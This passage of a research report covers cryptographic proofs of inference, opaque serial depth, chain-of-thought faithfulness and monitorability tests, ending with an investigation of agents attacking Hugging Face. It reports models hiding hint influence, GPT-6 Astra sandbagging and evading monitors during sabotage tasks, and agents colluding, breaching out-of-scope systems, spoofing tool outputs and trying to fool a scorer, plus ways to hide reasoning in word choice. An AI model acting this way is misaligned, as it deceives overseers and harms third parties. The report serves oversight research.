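Older estimates make such proofs look less practical than they were. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM would need weeks for a 2,000-token reply, because they counted a separate proof for every token. In Solberg's comparison, the 803 seconds cover all 2,048 tokens.

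Proving the first text in the table took 50 times as long as running the model. But all except 16 of its tokens were prompt, and a model processes a prompt much faster than it generates text. Solberg reports that proving time hardly depends on how much of the text is prompt and how much is output. At the speed of Sable's server, about 27 tokens a second for one user, a chain of thought of 4,000 tokens would take longer to generate than to prove. A busy server generating 32 replies of that length at once would use only about 9 seconds of server time per reply, so proving would still take roughly ten times as long as generating.

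For now, few people would need a Sable proof. An auditor with a suitable graphics card and the weights could rerun the integer model in about two seconds and compare the result exactly, which is faster than checking the proof. The proof is useful to someone who has neither the card nor the weights. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

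FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it can handle a model with 400 billion parameters, and its proofs are about 19 MB. But by default, each proof covers only one token after a text of 1,024 tokens, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

Sable's verifier also has to see the entire text, including any instructions the provider placed before the user's question. A company that shows only a summary of a model's reasoning couldn't use Sable without revealing the rest. Song (2026) claims that *FlashProve-Next* keeps such text hidden and works with ordinary inference, without an integer version. This would remove two of the main obstacles, but the paper is an unreviewed preprint. One of its main results is a proof that took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and the argument that the method keeps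 private information hidden is still incomplete.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree and reveals only a few, along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method is better at detecting a substitute model than a small alteration, because a substitute should differ from the real model in many places, while a few samples would probably miss a single false value.

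The table compares the main options. The figures for delegation and proof come from Verde and Sable.

| Remedy | What the verifier must hold | Cost | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | The root, from before any dispute | Almost nothing | Later changes to the record |
| Rerun with recorded values | Weights, a suitable chip, the full text and the values | One pass over the text, and 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Another model or a clearly different prompt, but not text from elsewhere |
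| Rerun with a shared seed | Weights, a suitable chip, the full text and the seed | One pass over the text | Another model, wrong settings and most edits |
| Refereed delegation | The model's specification and a hash of its weights | About four ordinary runs | A wrong output, if one computer is honest |
| Cryptographic proof | The commitment to the weights, the full text and an ordinary computer | 93 seconds and 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | Any departure from the integer model |

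Even the strongest of these certifies only which computation ran. A proof could be correct whether the transcript contained a slip of 286 doses or the right figure. It would cover all the arithmetic inside the network without explaining any of it, so the argument in step 4 could still have played no part in the answer.

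## How much a model can compute without writing it down

A model that works out $3,280 before it writes step 1 has to calculate the clinic's whole bill inside the network. A large model can probably do that, since the bill has only five steps. But the design of standard language models limits how many dependent steps they can compute in a row before they have to write down an intermediate result.

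### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and processes that list in a fixed number of *layers*, one after another. In each layer, a token can also use information from earlier tokens, but only what those tokens computed in lower layers. At layer 10, for example, it can use what earlier tokens had computed by the end of layer 9. After the last layer, the system samples the next token, which enters the network at layer 1.

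A model's intermediate results move up through its layers or forward to later tokens, and only a written token brings a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Suppose each layer can do one step of a 1,000-step calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. A model with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps in one pass. It then has to write down an intermediate result from which the next pass can continue. The whole calculation takes at least 17 passes, so at least 16 intermediate results have to go through the text.

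Filler text doesn't get around this limit. Writing "let me think" a hundred times gives the model more places to compute things in parallel, but no chain of steps across those places can be longer than the number of layers.

Many tasks don't need a long chain of steps. To add up 1,024 numbers, a machine with enough processors can add 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs of results, and so on, and finish in 10 rounds. Complexity theorists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time can't be divided up this way, including some kinds of planning under uncertainty. A transformer probably has to write out its reasoning to solve large problems of this kind.

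### Measuring the longest unwritten chain

Counting layers measures this limit only crudely, because designers disagree about what a layer is. In a March 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *opaque serial depth*, which counts simple operations instead, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They treat the whole computation as a circuit of these operations and mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and each written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to another that doesn't pass through a third.

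A tiny network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result. The four units work at the same time, so this adds 2 to the depth.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds up the results in two rounds (2) and applies the function (1). This adds 4.
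3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2). This adds 3.

The depth is 9. Strictly, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same results. The size limit excludes a lookup table with an entry for every possible input, which would be shallow but too large to build. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit of reasonable size that gives the same results provides an upper bound on the depth.

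Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models by hand, which can take hours for each new design. They also released a program that calculates such bounds in seconds. Its bounds are 27–29% higher because it misses some shortcuts.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
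| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These figures are for the longest text each model accepts, but text length has little effect on them. Doubling it adds only 8 to the bound for the smallest model.

They also tried the program on a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer contains many small networks and each token uses only a few of them. The model had 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them used for any one token, and a depth of 4,096. Gemma 3 12B has a depth of 11,268, so they conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth. However, their test model had only 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, compared with 48 layers and 128,000 tokens for Gemma, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts.

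Later figures from the same program suggest the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,235 for a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model with 31 billion. The paper explains that the first figure is too high because the program counts the work of sorting tokens by expert and then restoring their order, which saves computing time but adds nothing to the model's reasoning. A fair comparison would need to exclude the sorting and use two models of similar size on texts of similar length.

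### Which outputs count as readable

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. To decide this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given output, or looking at what training has optimised that output for. A model that learned to write by imitating people probably uses words in roughly the way people do.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the second idea into a set of rules. According to Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, an output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

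1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
2. It consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that training. This excludes raw hidden states, and also new symbols that a model can use however it likes.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. For example, a second network could translate each hidden state into a long passage of English and back again without losing anything. The result would look like text, but the model would be using it to pass on hidden states.

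Training also mustn't trace errors back through the tokens. Developers train a network by tracing its errors back through the computation and adjusting the weights along the way. If this tracing included the tokens, training could turn them into whatever signal is most useful to the next pass. Standard models draw each token at random, which prevents errors from being traced through it.

Ordinary training after the first stage, such as reinforcement learning or training on another model's answers, doesn't affect the depth measure. It can change what a model writes, but it adds no layers and gives the model no new way to pass along hidden results. The depth stays the same even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way so that a company can work out the depth of a design before paying to train it. They also saw no clear point at which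 more reinforcement learning would make text unreadable.

Their circuits also use different operations. Each one can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can replace several operations in the Google version. This lowers the bound for the same model, Gemma 3 1B, from 4,490 to 1,954. Depths are therefore comparable only if they are calculated by the same rules, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report their models' depths as multiples of a public model's depth.

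### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give this approximation:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the hidden size (how many numbers the network keeps for each token), S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Most of the depth comes from long sums, and adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Each layer has four sums over about d numbers and one over all S tokens. The constant 17 covers a shorter sum and various single operations.

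Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens:

- log₂ 8,192 = 13 and log₂ 131,072 = 17
- Each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86
- The model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the length of the text would add 60 to the depth, or about 1%, while doubling the number of layers would double it. The figure of 5,160 applies to the whole session, whether the model writes ten tokens or 100,000, because each token can be read and the count restarts there.

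Suppose the same model reasons by feeding its final hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing tokens. After 1,000 such steps, the longest unreadable chain has a length of 1,000 × 5,160 = 5,160,000.

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They found that depth has grown slowly, rising with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If that continues and training budgets keep growing at their recent rate, depth will double every three to four years. Developers have instead lengthened models' chains of reasoning by having them write more.

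### Latent reasoning, loops and memories

Several new designs would let results skip the text. The table applies Redwood's rules to the 60-layer model above.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Reasons in ordinary text, of any length | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers four times for each token | 20,640 |
| Stores hidden states as memories, in a chain of 100 | 516,000 |
| Feeds hidden states back for 1,000 steps | 5,160,000 |

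*Latent reasoning* means thinking in hidden states instead of words. The best-known method, COCONUT, works like the 1,000-step example. A milder version feeds back a weighted mixture of several likely tokens instead of one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count this mixture as readable, since it consists of tokens and involves no new training. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such mixtures were not part of the training that taught the model to write. Over 1,000 steps, the depths under these two views differ by a factor of 1,000.

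*Looped* models run the same layers several times before they produce a token. Two runs through 60 layers have the same depth as one run through 120, so looping is not necessarily worse than adding layers. But some designs let the operator change the number of loops without training a new model, and doubling that number once increases depth as much as years of ordinary growth.

Some looped designs remove this limit. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but saves memory by storing the results of only five, so that loop 6 overwrites loop 1. The first loop on the next token then reads the previous token's loop 6 result. The model can therefore continue its hidden computation from one token to the next, making the chain about five loops longer each time. A cap of ten loops per token would not limit the total depth, which grows with the length of the text.

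Memory can have a similar effect over longer periods. Plain-text notes don't extend the computation a model can do without writing it down, because each note can be read. But if a model stores hidden states, reads them in a later session and stores new ones based on them, the unwritten computation can continue for as long as the model is in use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the size of such a system and the length of its text don't alone set a limit on this computation.

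Real models can be hard to classify. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both a draft and a set of hidden numbers from each revision to the next. Its depth is 608,016 if those numbers are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable, or 28.6 and 1.1 times the depth of the matching Gemma 4 model, respectively. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger figure by about two thirds.

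To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues replaced the hidden numbers with a simplified version that kept only a few likely tokens for each position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science when they kept either the eight most likely tokens or only those with a probability of at least 3%. Most tokens above the 3% threshold matched or resembled the final word for that position or a neighbouring one. Many of the top eight were arbitrary, because the model had often already given its first choice a high probability.

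This is fairly good evidence that DiffusionGemma does little hidden reasoning between drafts. But Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive, and they warn that other training methods or larger blocks could make such models harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues still give DiffusionGemma a high depth because its hidden numbers never had a human-readable meaning. They also doubt that tools for reading hidden states will work as well on larger models.

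Outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose about closed models. Press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessors', may be a looped model. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced.

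Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report depth for both internal prototypes and released models. Outside evaluators would check the reports. The evaluators wouldn't need to see the design, since they could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims.

### What the measure leaves out

Opaque serial depth limits how long a chain of reasoning a model can carry out without writing it down, but a model may use much less of that depth or learn to use more of it. Developers can train a model to do several steps in one pass instead of writing them out as it did before. The text then shows less of the reasoning, although the opaque serial depth hasn't changed.

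The measure also treats all operations alike. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive calculations that each add about 100 to the depth, or about 12,200 in total. Each calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

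They are less sure about Kimi-K3, another open model, which carries a running summary from token to token. A much shallower circuit could produce the same summary, even though the process looks like a hidden chain as long as the text, so the model's depth increases only moderately under the definition. They consider this somewhat worrying, though probably less so than if the same depth came from more layers.

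A bound on depth does not limit how much a model computes in parallel. A single pass can compare thousands of options at once, as long as no comparison depends on a long chain of earlier ones. Groups of agents can compute even more. If many agents that already reason in hidden states start exchanging those states instead of text, the depth may hardly change, while the amount of unreadable computation grows with the size of the group. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. In a related example from Redwood Research, agents share parts of their stored hidden states, which could let them communicate unseen with little increase in depth.

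Low depth also doesn't guarantee that the text is honest or even legible. The argument shows that intermediate results of a long calculation must pass through the tokens, but not that they appear there in plain words. Gemma 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, so one token can carry up to 18 bits. A model could in principle hide a number in its choice of synonyms while appearing to discuss something else. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can do this and expect that enough training aimed at it would eventually produce a model that does.

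Even plain text can leave out the reasoning that links one result to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model that first drafts "The answer is 8" and then "The answer is 7". Both drafts are readable, so the depth is low, but a reader can't tell why the answer changed.

The measure is most reassuring about harmful plans that need many dependent steps, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company. A model with low depth would have to do much of that planning in its text. But a bias towards the lower bill would need no planning, so it could decide the result of step 4 of the clinic's bill within a single pass, however shallow the network is.

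## Testing whether the written reasoning is what the model used

Opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning a model could leave out of its text. Researchers have to experiment on a particular model to find out how much it actually leaves out.

### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

A transcript is *sound* if every step follows from what it cites, and *faithful* if the steps it lists are the ones that led the model to its answer. A transcript can have either property without the other.

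Reasoning can be sound but unfaithful even in simple addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network looked up the approximate sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts worked on the exact sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Every step of that explanation would pass a check, even though the network had used a different method.

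*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case. The researchers asked a small Llama model to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the last 7, and got 105 instead of 147. Inside the network, a signal associated with multiplication was unusually strong at that point. When the researchers switched that signal off, the model did the steps in the right order. The mistake in the text therefore seems to have reflected a mistake in the model's computation.

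Barez and colleagues define "faithful" more strictly, requiring the chain of thought to be sound as well. Keeping faithfulness and soundness separate is more useful for an auditor, because a developer needs a faithful record of bad reasoning to find out what went wrong.

### The case against reading a chain of thought as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain how a model reached its answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

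Much of the evidence comes from experiments with hints. In one, researchers reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for choosing B and never mentioned the pattern.

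More recent models also left such influences out of their written reasoning. When researchers put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose it, but Claude acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. On a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", a model invented arithmetic that produced 4.

Barez and colleagues also describe silent corrections. A model might write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct length of 13 a few lines later without comment. Nothing earlier in the record supports 13, so it must have come from somewhere other than the written steps, and a step checker would catch the change. The models that chose B would be much harder for it to catch, because a good argument for B can be valid even if the model had another reason for choosing it.

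### Text that the task requires

One reply is that these experiments mostly involve reasoning the model could do without writing anything. Following a hint takes very little computation, and the model explained how it added 36 and 59 only after it had the answer. Written reasoning is harder to fake when the model needs it to reach the answer, as it does when a calculation is too long for a single pass through the network.

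OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect that a reasoning model's chain of thought contains thinking the model actually uses. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before they answer, and this training favours whatever text helps them get the answer right. Older models wrote out their reasoning only when prompted, and had to keep it as polite and harmless as any other reply.

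This doesn't solve the problem with the clinic's step 4, where a bias towards the lower bill could affect the result without any written reasoning. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 show that even models trained to reason can leave such influences out of what they write. Barez and colleagues are more persuasive about short judgements, while their critics are more persuasive about long calculations.

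A chain of thought may give a monitor good evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain how the model reached its answer, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, citing work by Emmons and colleagues. For example, if an agent writes that it plans to cheat on a test, an overseer can act on that without knowing what else influenced the agent.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

The most direct test of a written step is to change it. The researcher cuts off the chain of thought after that step, alters or deletes the step, and lets the model continue from there. Because model outputs are partly random, the researcher has to do this many times and compare the results with continuations of the original text.

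Suppose we change 276 doses to 286 in step 2 of the clinic's bill. If the model then writes that the clinic pays $3,580, it is using the number in the text. If it still arrives at $3,280, it may have worked out the answer before writing step 2, or it may have noticed the error and silently corrected it. We can't tell which from this result, so it is better to change something the model can't easily recalculate from the question.

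The judgement in step 4 is a better candidate. If we change it to say that the grant doesn't cover second doses, and the model then writes $8,280, the final figure depends on step 4. But we still don't know why the model decided that the grant covered them. To test for a bias towards the clinic, we can leave the chain of thought alone and change the question, for example by telling the model that it works for the grant office. If the model then interprets the same wording differently, and never mentions who it works for in its reasoning, the written reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer.

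Barez and colleagues propose treating a written claim as irrelevant if the model gives the same answer after the claim is replaced with its opposite. Some good arguments would fail this demanding test. A conclusion that rests on 200 studies shouldn't change when one of them turns out to be wrong, and prover-estimator debate only works well for arguments of this kind. For such arguments, it makes more sense to change many claims at once.

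A fixed format may make a model more likely to use the reasoning it writes. Senatorov and colleagues trained models to write arithmetic as executable graphs, and report that these models tended to derive their answers from the graphs instead of writing the graphs to justify answers they already had.

### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Changing steps one at a time is slow, and people who oversee AI agents often want to know something narrower, such as whether an agent cheated. OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict such properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor, usually another model, may see the chain of thought, only the model's actions and answers, or everything.

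In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability, with 24 test environments in total. They fall into three types:

| Type | What the researchers know | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They changed something, such as adding a hint, and the model's behaviour changed | Evidence that the change influenced the model |
| Process | Experts have listed the few possible ways to solve the task | The steps the model took |
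| Outcome property | They can measure something about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests | Signs of that property in the reasoning or actions |

The main score is called g-mean². According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), it is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and *specificity* is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and doesn't flag 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so it scores zero.

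Hints complicate the scoring, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose a model chooses option C in 50% of runs without a hint and 80% with one. Then the hint changed the answer in at least 30 of every 80 hinted runs that end in C, or 37.5%. A monitor that detects the hint's influence in 37.5% of those runs gets the maximum score of 1, and one that detects it in 30% gets 0.30/0.375, or 0.8. Unlike g-mean², this score also gives 1 to a monitor that flags every run, so it needs a separate check for false alarms.

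OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test for reasoning about whether to please the user.

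OpenAI also compared models whose initial training varied about 100-fold in computing power. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing and slight loss of ability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some differences between the models may be due to chance.

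Asking the model about its behaviour afterwards also helped the monitor. The researchers asked questions such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the chain of thought the model produced when answering. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply. OpenAI concludes that models were not forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in their reasoning.

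These evaluations can show that a monitor misses things, which a scan for mismatches between the reasoning and the answer cannot do on its own. But each evaluation tests only one property, and a model may detect that it is being tested. A high score on a test that uses hints therefore doesn't guarantee that a monitor would detect a plan to sabotage a company's software.

### Whether models can control their reasoning

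Monitors would become less useful if a model could control what its chain of thought reveals. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested a simpler ability, following instructions about how to reason. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined an ordinary problem with such an instruction, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words related to the problem.

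The 13 models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, then kept failing. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, compliance also dropped by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly.

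OpenAI took this as a sign that models would also struggle to hide their reasoning. But a model that is bad at writing in lowercase could still be good at hiding a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and on the monitorability test. A low control score is some reassurance, but developers still need to measure monitorability directly.

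### What training does to the record

If the automated graders used in reinforcement learning also scored the chain of thought, the model could learn to keep bad intentions out of the text while still acting on them. OpenAI says it keeps chains of thought away from these graders, and it has committed not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models.

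Drori and colleagues found in 2025 that training can still make a chain of thought less informative when graders see only the output. One reason is that the same network writes the thoughts and the answer, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may also start to write harmless-looking thoughts. The other reason is that thoughts come before the answer and affect it, so training also strengthens thoughts that tend to precede a good score.

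Suppose a grader penalises biased readings of grants. A model that writes "this reading would save the clinic $5,000" may be more likely to then give a biased answer and lose marks, so training would make that sentence rarer. We can't tell from the chain of thought alone whether the model has become less biased or has just stopped mentioning the money.

OpenAI also warned in its 2025 study that limits on the length of reasoning could encourage models to write less of it down. In two of OpenAI's own large reinforcement learning runs, however, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. Two runs are not much evidence, and OpenAI said much larger ones could have a different effect.

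Researchers have also begun to train models to be easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* develops and tests three methods for making a chain of thought reveal the influence of hints and similar changes. This seems worth trying, but because it rewards the model for what the text reveals in a known kind of test, the model might learn to mention obvious hints without revealing more about anything else.

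### GPT-6 Astra

The encouraging results from 2025 do not hold for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, a technical report on safety, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

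Astra also has more control over its reasoning than Sol. Forkast reports controllability scores of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. If the tests are comparable, Astra's score is about four times the highest in OpenAI's earlier study.

According to system card passages in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the fall appeared both in ordinary tests and in tests that encouraged the model to evade monitors. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

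OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text about something else. It therefore thinks the risk of evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument about opaque serial depth. But well-hidden reasoning would be hard to find, so the lack of evidence for it tells us less than a successful test for hidden reasoning would.

OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning it is more likely to stay within the limits it has been given. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, but a model that is harder to monitor might also get fewer flags for the same behaviour. Investigators can't easily separate these explanations unless they can establish what the model did without relying on its chain of thought.

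The cause of the decline is unclear, though Astra's reported looped design may have contributed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, from October 2026, found that more loops made models harder to monitor on some tasks under stress tests, while monitorability stayed fairly stable on others. But Astra's training also differed from Sol's, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the decline came from the design.

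Fortune (2026) reports that several safety researchers were more worried about other companies adopting looped designs and taking them further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Checking the network's internal features

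One such method examines the network while it writes each step. Zhao and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR conference in 2026, tried to predict from this internal activity whether a step was wrong. They used Llama 3.1 8B and built their checker in four stages:

1. They replaced part of each layer with a *transcoder*, a substitute trained to give nearly the same output. A transcoder uses a large set of *features*, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to, such as multiplication.
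2. For each written step, they drew a graph of which features and words had influenced which others on the way to the output.
3. They summarised the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
4. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

They tested the classifier on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. The table shows the percentage of the time that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

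| Training data | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 76 | 70 | 44 |
| Arithmetic | 62 | 92 | 57 |
| GSM8K | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| All three | 65 | 91 | 71 |
| Best of ten other methods | 59 | 76 | 63 |

The classifier did better than the other methods when it had trained on the same kind of task. It usually did badly on a new kind of task, and in two cases it did worse than guessing. Different kinds of mistake evidently leave different traces in the network. An auditor would therefore need labelled examples of the kind of reasoning being audited, and those labels would be hard to get for judgements like the clinic's step 4.

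The method also raises far too many false alarms to be used alone. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in GSM8K solutions, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. Even in arithmetic, it would have to flag 37%. Zhao and colleagues say it takes too much computation for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

The classifier predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful. The interventions are more relevant to faithfulness. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the classifier flagged the faulty step, and the researchers traced its most suspicious signal to a single multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

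These experiments link particular written steps to particular causes inside the network, which reading the text alone cannot do. But they are only two examples, from a small model doing short calculations. The graphs also describe the version of the model with transcoders, which may not always compute things the same way as the original.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from about 1,300 agent transcripts with full chains of thought, and from the messages that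 agents sent each other.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators could work out much of the sequence of events by comparing the two sets of records. To see how complete the transcripts were, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. They found the exact action that sent 93 of them and the likely sender of another 6. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

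The chains of thought also gave a fairly convincing account of the agents' motives. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject calculated flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

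The agents' behavior supports this account. They spent days trying to make the flags look legitimate, which would have been pointless unless they expected someone or something to check. A classifier also labeled 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, though the investigators had no time to examine its labels carefully.

The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack as off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Ethical concerns rarely changed what they did, but there were exceptions. One agent asked the others whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent appears to have dropped the idea. Its reasoning, message and behaviour were consistent.

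Some records of the agents' actions were unreliable because agents had learned to make their software tools report false results. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such results. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A cryptographic commitment to the finished transcript wouldn't have revealed this, because the false result was already in the transcript when the commitment was made.

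In that case the agent's own reasoning revealed the trick by noting that the false output had worked. The investigators searched for agents that planned to manipulate their chains of thought and found none. They suggest that OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought may have left the models unconcerned about a scorer reading them. All the false results they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

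The investigators had much less evidence about what the agents didn't write. Their searches found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, but a search can miss things, and a model can act on something it never puts into words. Readers of the report have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, and they had to paraphrase the rest.

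Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

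The investigation's agreed scope excluded how training had produced this behaviour. The investigators also couldn't test the agents' stated motives by experiment, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. If they had been able to run it, they could have told new copies that nobody would read their transcripts, then watched whether those copies still attacked Hugging Face.
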